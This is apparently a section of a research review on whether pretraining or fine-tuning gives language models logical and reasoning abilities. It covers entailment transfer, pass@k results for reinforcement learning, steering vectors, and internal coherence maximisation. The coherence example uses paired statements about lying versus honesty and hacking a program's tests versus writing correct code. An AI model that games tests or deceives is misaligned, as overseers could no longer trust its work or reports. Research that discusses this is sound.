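A network that has picked up some logic in pretraining should learn a logical task faster than one that starts from random weights. Traylor, Pavlick and Feiman (2021) tested this in *Transferring Representations of Logical Connectives*, using an artificial language so that knowledge of the world couldn't help. A program wrote 500,000 formulas from meaningless symbols and logical connectives, leaving out contradictions such as "A and not A". Some networks first learned to predict these formulas one symbol at a time. Traylor and colleagues then trained those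 networks and randomly initialised ones on 100,000 pairs of formulas to judge whether one formula entails the other. Guessing would score 50%.

| Network | From random weights | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM, an older design that reads one symbol at a time | 68.7% | 70.4% |
| Transformer, the design behind present language models | 64.0% | 70.5% |

Most of the pretrained LSTMs improved early, while many of those without pretraining needed many more passes through the data first. The final accuracies were closer. The 1.7-point difference for LSTMs could be luck, because each figure in the table is the best of many training settings, chosen on the same 5,000 test pairs.

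Traylor and colleagues also tested axioms, such as the rule that A entails "not not A". All the networks did badly, even when A was a single clause. A much simpler model that ignores the order of the symbols did better on these tests, although it was barely above chance on the main task. Pretraining had made entailment somewhat easier to learn, but the pretrained networks still did not handle "not" reliably.

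Faster learning can also have causes unrelated to logic. A pretrained network may already represent where the parts of a formula begin and end, or its weights may be a more suitable size. A good control would pretrain another network on text with a similar structure but no logic, as Cheng and colleagues did with nested brackets. Even if the network pretrained on logic learned faster than this control, that would show that it was better prepared to learn the task, not that it could already do it.

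Current language models can learn some logical rules without any change to their weights. In *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025) gave models descriptions such as "medium blue rectangle", with labels for whether each object was "wudsy". The models had to work out the rule, which might be "blue or small, but not both". The language models' answers matched human behaviour at least as well as those of statistical models with "and", "or" and "not" built in. This suggests that language models can combine concepts logically without being fine-tuned on such a task. However, some of them were chat models, which had already had other fine-tuning. People also make mistakes on these tasks, so matching their answers is different from obeying logic.

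### Sampling the base model many times

Much of the recent dispute is about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this method, a model writes many solutions to a problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful solutions more likely. Yue and colleagues asked whether this lets models solve problems that the base model couldn't. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of solving a problem within k attempts is

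1 − (1 − p)^k

Here is an invented example with two problems:

| Model | p, problem 1 | p, problem 2 | Average pass@1 | Average pass@128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.05 | 0.05 | 5% | 99.9% |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.9 | 0 | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is far better with one attempt, but the base model can solve more problems given enough attempts. Yue and colleagues found this pattern on several mathematics benchmarks with models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points higher than the trained model at 128 attempts. In a separate experiment, training raised the share of training problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts (pass@256) fell. On AIME24, a set of competition problems, the base model could also solve nearly every problem the trained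 model solved.

Yue and colleagues checked whether the base model was reaching right answers by luck. They read its written solutions to the hardest problems it solved in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, and found at least one sound solution for 24 out of 25. For AIME24, they found one for 5 out of 6, leaving out one unclear case. As a positive control, they tested a model trained on solutions written by a stronger model, and it stayed well above its base model at every k. The test can therefore detect an increase in the range of problems a model can solve, and they found no such increase from reinforcement learning.

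These results are good evidence that the reinforcement learning studied mainly elicits abilities the model already had. This can still be valuable, since raising the chance of success from 5% to 90% makes an unreliable model useful. Failure in a limited number of attempts also doesn't prove that an ability is missing. A model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts on average has only about a 10% chance of solving it at least once in 1,024 attempts.

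Repeated sampling also can't show whether a model understands a logical statement such as "Paris is not in France" if the model only has to answer yes or no. A coin toss has a 99.9% chance of giving the right answer at least once in ten tries, and a model could do the same by guessing. Researchers would have to ask for something that is hard to guess, such as a proof.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) takes the other side, and its full title ends with "Beyond the Base Model". A curriculum orders training problems, typically from easy to hard, which could plausibly help a model learn problems it almost never solves at first. Yue and colleagues' training runs mostly used eight attempts per problem. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, there is less than a 1% chance that any of the eight succeeds, so the model almost never gets a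 reward to learn from. If practice on easier problems first raises the chance per attempt to 10%, the chance of at least one success is 57%. A series of such steps could lead to solutions that the base model would practically never produce, and it would then be reasonable to call the ability new. Yue and colleagues limit their claim to current methods and leave open whether more training could take a model past its base.

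### Steering the base model

Another test is to change the base model's activations so that it behaves like the fine-tuned one. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, studied models that write out long chains of reasoning. They grouped the sentences in these chains into 5 to 15 categories, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. For each category, they fitted a steering vector that pushes the base model towards that kind of step. The base model then wrote the solutions, while the fine-tuned model ran alongside it and determined which vector to apply and when.

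Three of their comparisons used the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B. The table shows accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark, and the last column uses the formula from the Llama example.

| How the fine-tuned model was trained | Base | Base with steering | Fine-tuned | Share of improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
| Imitation of a stronger model | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% |
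| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14% |

Across all the models and three benchmarks that Venhoff and colleagues tested, steering achieved about 76% of the improvement from reinforcement learning and 11% of the improvement from imitation. They conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning skills it already has, whereas imitation gives it new ones. This agrees with Yue and colleagues' results, which came from a very different method. The low figure for imitation is less certain because, as Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge, their vectors may have failed to capture the new skills.

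The bigger concern is how much the fine-tuned model contributes. Venhoff and colleagues steered only about 5% to 12% of the tokens in the reinforcement learning comparisons, and argue that this is too little to convey correct answers. But choosing among 15 vectors at 100 places in a solution can in principle convey 100 × log₂ 15, or about 390 bits, and a three-digit answer takes only 10. Their controls are more convincing. The base model did worse with random vectors than with no steering. When they kept the fitted vectors but chose the categories at random, the share fell from about 77% to between 20% and 28%. The base model therefore responds to these particular directions, and the timing matters a great deal. Running the same procedure with a simple rule for the timing would show how much of the success came from the fine-tuned model.

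Steering is also more like training than it sounds. Adding the same vector to a layer's output at every token has exactly the same effect as adding it to that layer's bias, which is part of the weights in many networks. But steering changes far fewer numbers, perhaps 4,096 instead of eight billion. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) cites earlier work in which trained steering vectors matched fully fine-tuned models. When such a small change is enough, the base model must already contain most of what the task requires.

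Sometimes a base model has a representation but doesn't use it for the behavior that appears after fine-tuning. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) studied backtracking, in which a model abandons a line of reasoning and returns to an earlier point. A vector computed from the base model's activations made the fine-tuned model backtrack but didn't have this effect on the base model. Fine-tuning seems to have connected an existing representation to a new use. Probing the base model alone would miss this change, while steering it alone would suggest that the representation was new. Fine-tuning could do the same with a representation of negation.

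These steering experiments mostly concern mathematics. Blocking attention in Zhou and colleagues' experiment is the closest equivalent for negation.

### Transfer to constraints not trained on

If fine-tuning a model on negation alone also makes its answers about "and" more coherent, its knowledge of "and" probably came from pretraining, since the fine-tuning examples contained nothing about it. If only negation improves, the fine-tuning may have taught the model something narrow, or a shortcut.

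Pirozelli and colleagues tested transfer between whole datasets. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on one set of logic problems, froze it, and fitted a new probe to another set. The table shows the accuracy of the best probe.

| Fine-tuned on | Tested on FOLIO | LogicNLI | RuleTaker | SimpleLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.9% | 25.5% | 50.0% | 61.2% |
| LogicNLI | 36.6% | 68.0% | 69.4% | 62.1% |
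| RuleTaker | 40.3% | 36.0% | 99.4% | 62.9% |
| SimpleLogic | 32.9% | 25.4% | 51.0% | 92.4% |

The model fine-tuned on RuleTaker gained only 1.7 points on SimpleLogic, which uses a simpler part of the same logic. A difference that small on 1,417 test problems could easily be due to chance. Pirozelli and colleagues conclude that the models acquired little or no general logical ability and mostly learned statistical features of each dataset. That conclusion is slightly too negative, because training on LogicNLI raised accuracy on RuleTaker from 50% to 69%. But the test was lenient, since each new probe was trained on labelled examples from the dataset it was tested on.

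Strong transfer would not show that the logic was already there, because fine-tuning might itself have built a general ability. Giving a randomly initialised network the same training would test this. If that network transfers just as well, the training was sufficient without pretraining, but if only the pretrained network transfers, pretraining supplied something essential.

### Internal coherence maximisation

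Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, developed a method that was designed to elicit. Internal coherence maximisation uses a base model to label a set of examples, with no correct answers provided, and then fine-tunes the model on those labels. It looks for the labels D that maximise

U(D) = α Σ log P(label i | all other labelled examples) − I(D)

The sum measures mutual predictability, which is how well the model can guess each label when the others are in its prompt. I(D) counts logical inconsistencies, and α, which usually starts at 50, sets the balance between the two. The constraints are simple, such as that "response A is better than B" and "B is better than A" can't both be true.

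Wen and colleagues illustrate the idea with four statements: (1) lying is more harmless than honesty, (2) the reverse of (1), (3) hacking a program's tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and (4) the reverse of (3). The probabilities below are invented.

| Labels for 1 to 4 | Probability of each label, given the others | α × sum of logs | I(D) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| false, true, false, true | 0.9 | −21.1 | 0 | −21.1 |
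| false, true, true, false | 0.5 | −138.6 | 0 | −138.6 |
| all true | 0.95 | −10.3 | 4 | −14.3 |

The first set of labels follows a single idea of harmlessness, so each label is easy to predict from the rest. The second is logically consistent but mixes two opposite ideas. The third is absurd and still has the highest score, because identical labels are very predictable and the penalty is small. (I(D) counts each of the two contradictions twice.) Wen and colleagues also found that maximising the score alone left many contradictions, so their algorithm repairs them directly:

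1. Give a few examples, usually eight, random labels and repair any contradictions.
2. Pick an example and give it the label that the model finds most likely, given the other labelled examples.
3. If the new label contradicts another, try all consistent combinations for that pair and keep the one with the best score.
4. Accept the change if it raises U. If it lowers U by d, accept it with probability e^(−d/T). T starts at 10 and gradually falls, so a drop of 5 has a 61% chance of acceptance at first and about a 1% chance after 2,000 steps.
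5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then fine-tune the model on the final labels.

The table compares the results with contrast-consistent search (CCS), whose loss uses only negation and confidence, and with fine-tuning on labels from outside the model. The three tasks are to check solutions to school mathematics problems, recognise common misconceptions, and choose the more helpful and harmless of two responses.

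| Task | CCS | Internal coherence maximisation | Outside labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct answers) |
| TruthfulQA | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct answers) |
| Alpaca | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% (one person's judgement per example) |

Logic contributes less to this algorithm than its name suggests. Removing the consistency requirement made results on TruthfulQA only moderately worse. The requirement was crucial on Alpaca, because without it the algorithm almost always gave every example the same label. Wen and colleagues think that mutual predictability is the main reason for their success and that logical consistency mostly serves to prevent this failure.

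The gains in accuracy look like elicitation. The method used no correct labels, so the information in the labels it produced must have come from the base model. When Wen and colleagues replaced these labels with others that were equally accurate but had random errors, the model did worse. They also tested the method on a preference that no base model could know, for poems that mention the sun, and it did no better than guessing. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory that fits these results. It treats the pretrained model as a prior, a starting assumption about which answers go together, and shows that methods of this kind succeed when the prior is close to the process that generated the data. Another possible explanation for the gains is that Llama had seen some of the benchmark answers in pretraining, which Wen and colleagues couldn't check.

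The method may elicit something other than the truth. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested related methods on political statements from a fact-checking website. When the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, nearly all the methods produced labels that matched the statement's political leaning better than its accuracy. One of these methods repeatedly puts the model's own labels back into its prompt. Canavan and colleagues didn't test internal coherence maximisation, but they cite a finding that this simpler method produces labels of similar accuracy, so both may share the weakness.

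Accuracy doesn't show whether the method finds logic in the model or teaches it. The weights stay fixed during the search, as they do in discovery, but the algorithm imposes the constraint, so consistent labels are not evidence about the base model's own logic. If fine-tuning then makes the model less likely to prefer both A to B and B to A on new examples, it has taught the model to follow the constraint. A more informative test would use a rule the algorithm never checks, such as that a model that prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. Researchers could measure how often the base model, the final labels and the fine-tuned model each break this rule. If the labels broke it less often than the base model's separate answers, that would suggest that mutual predictability had brought out some order that the base model already contained.
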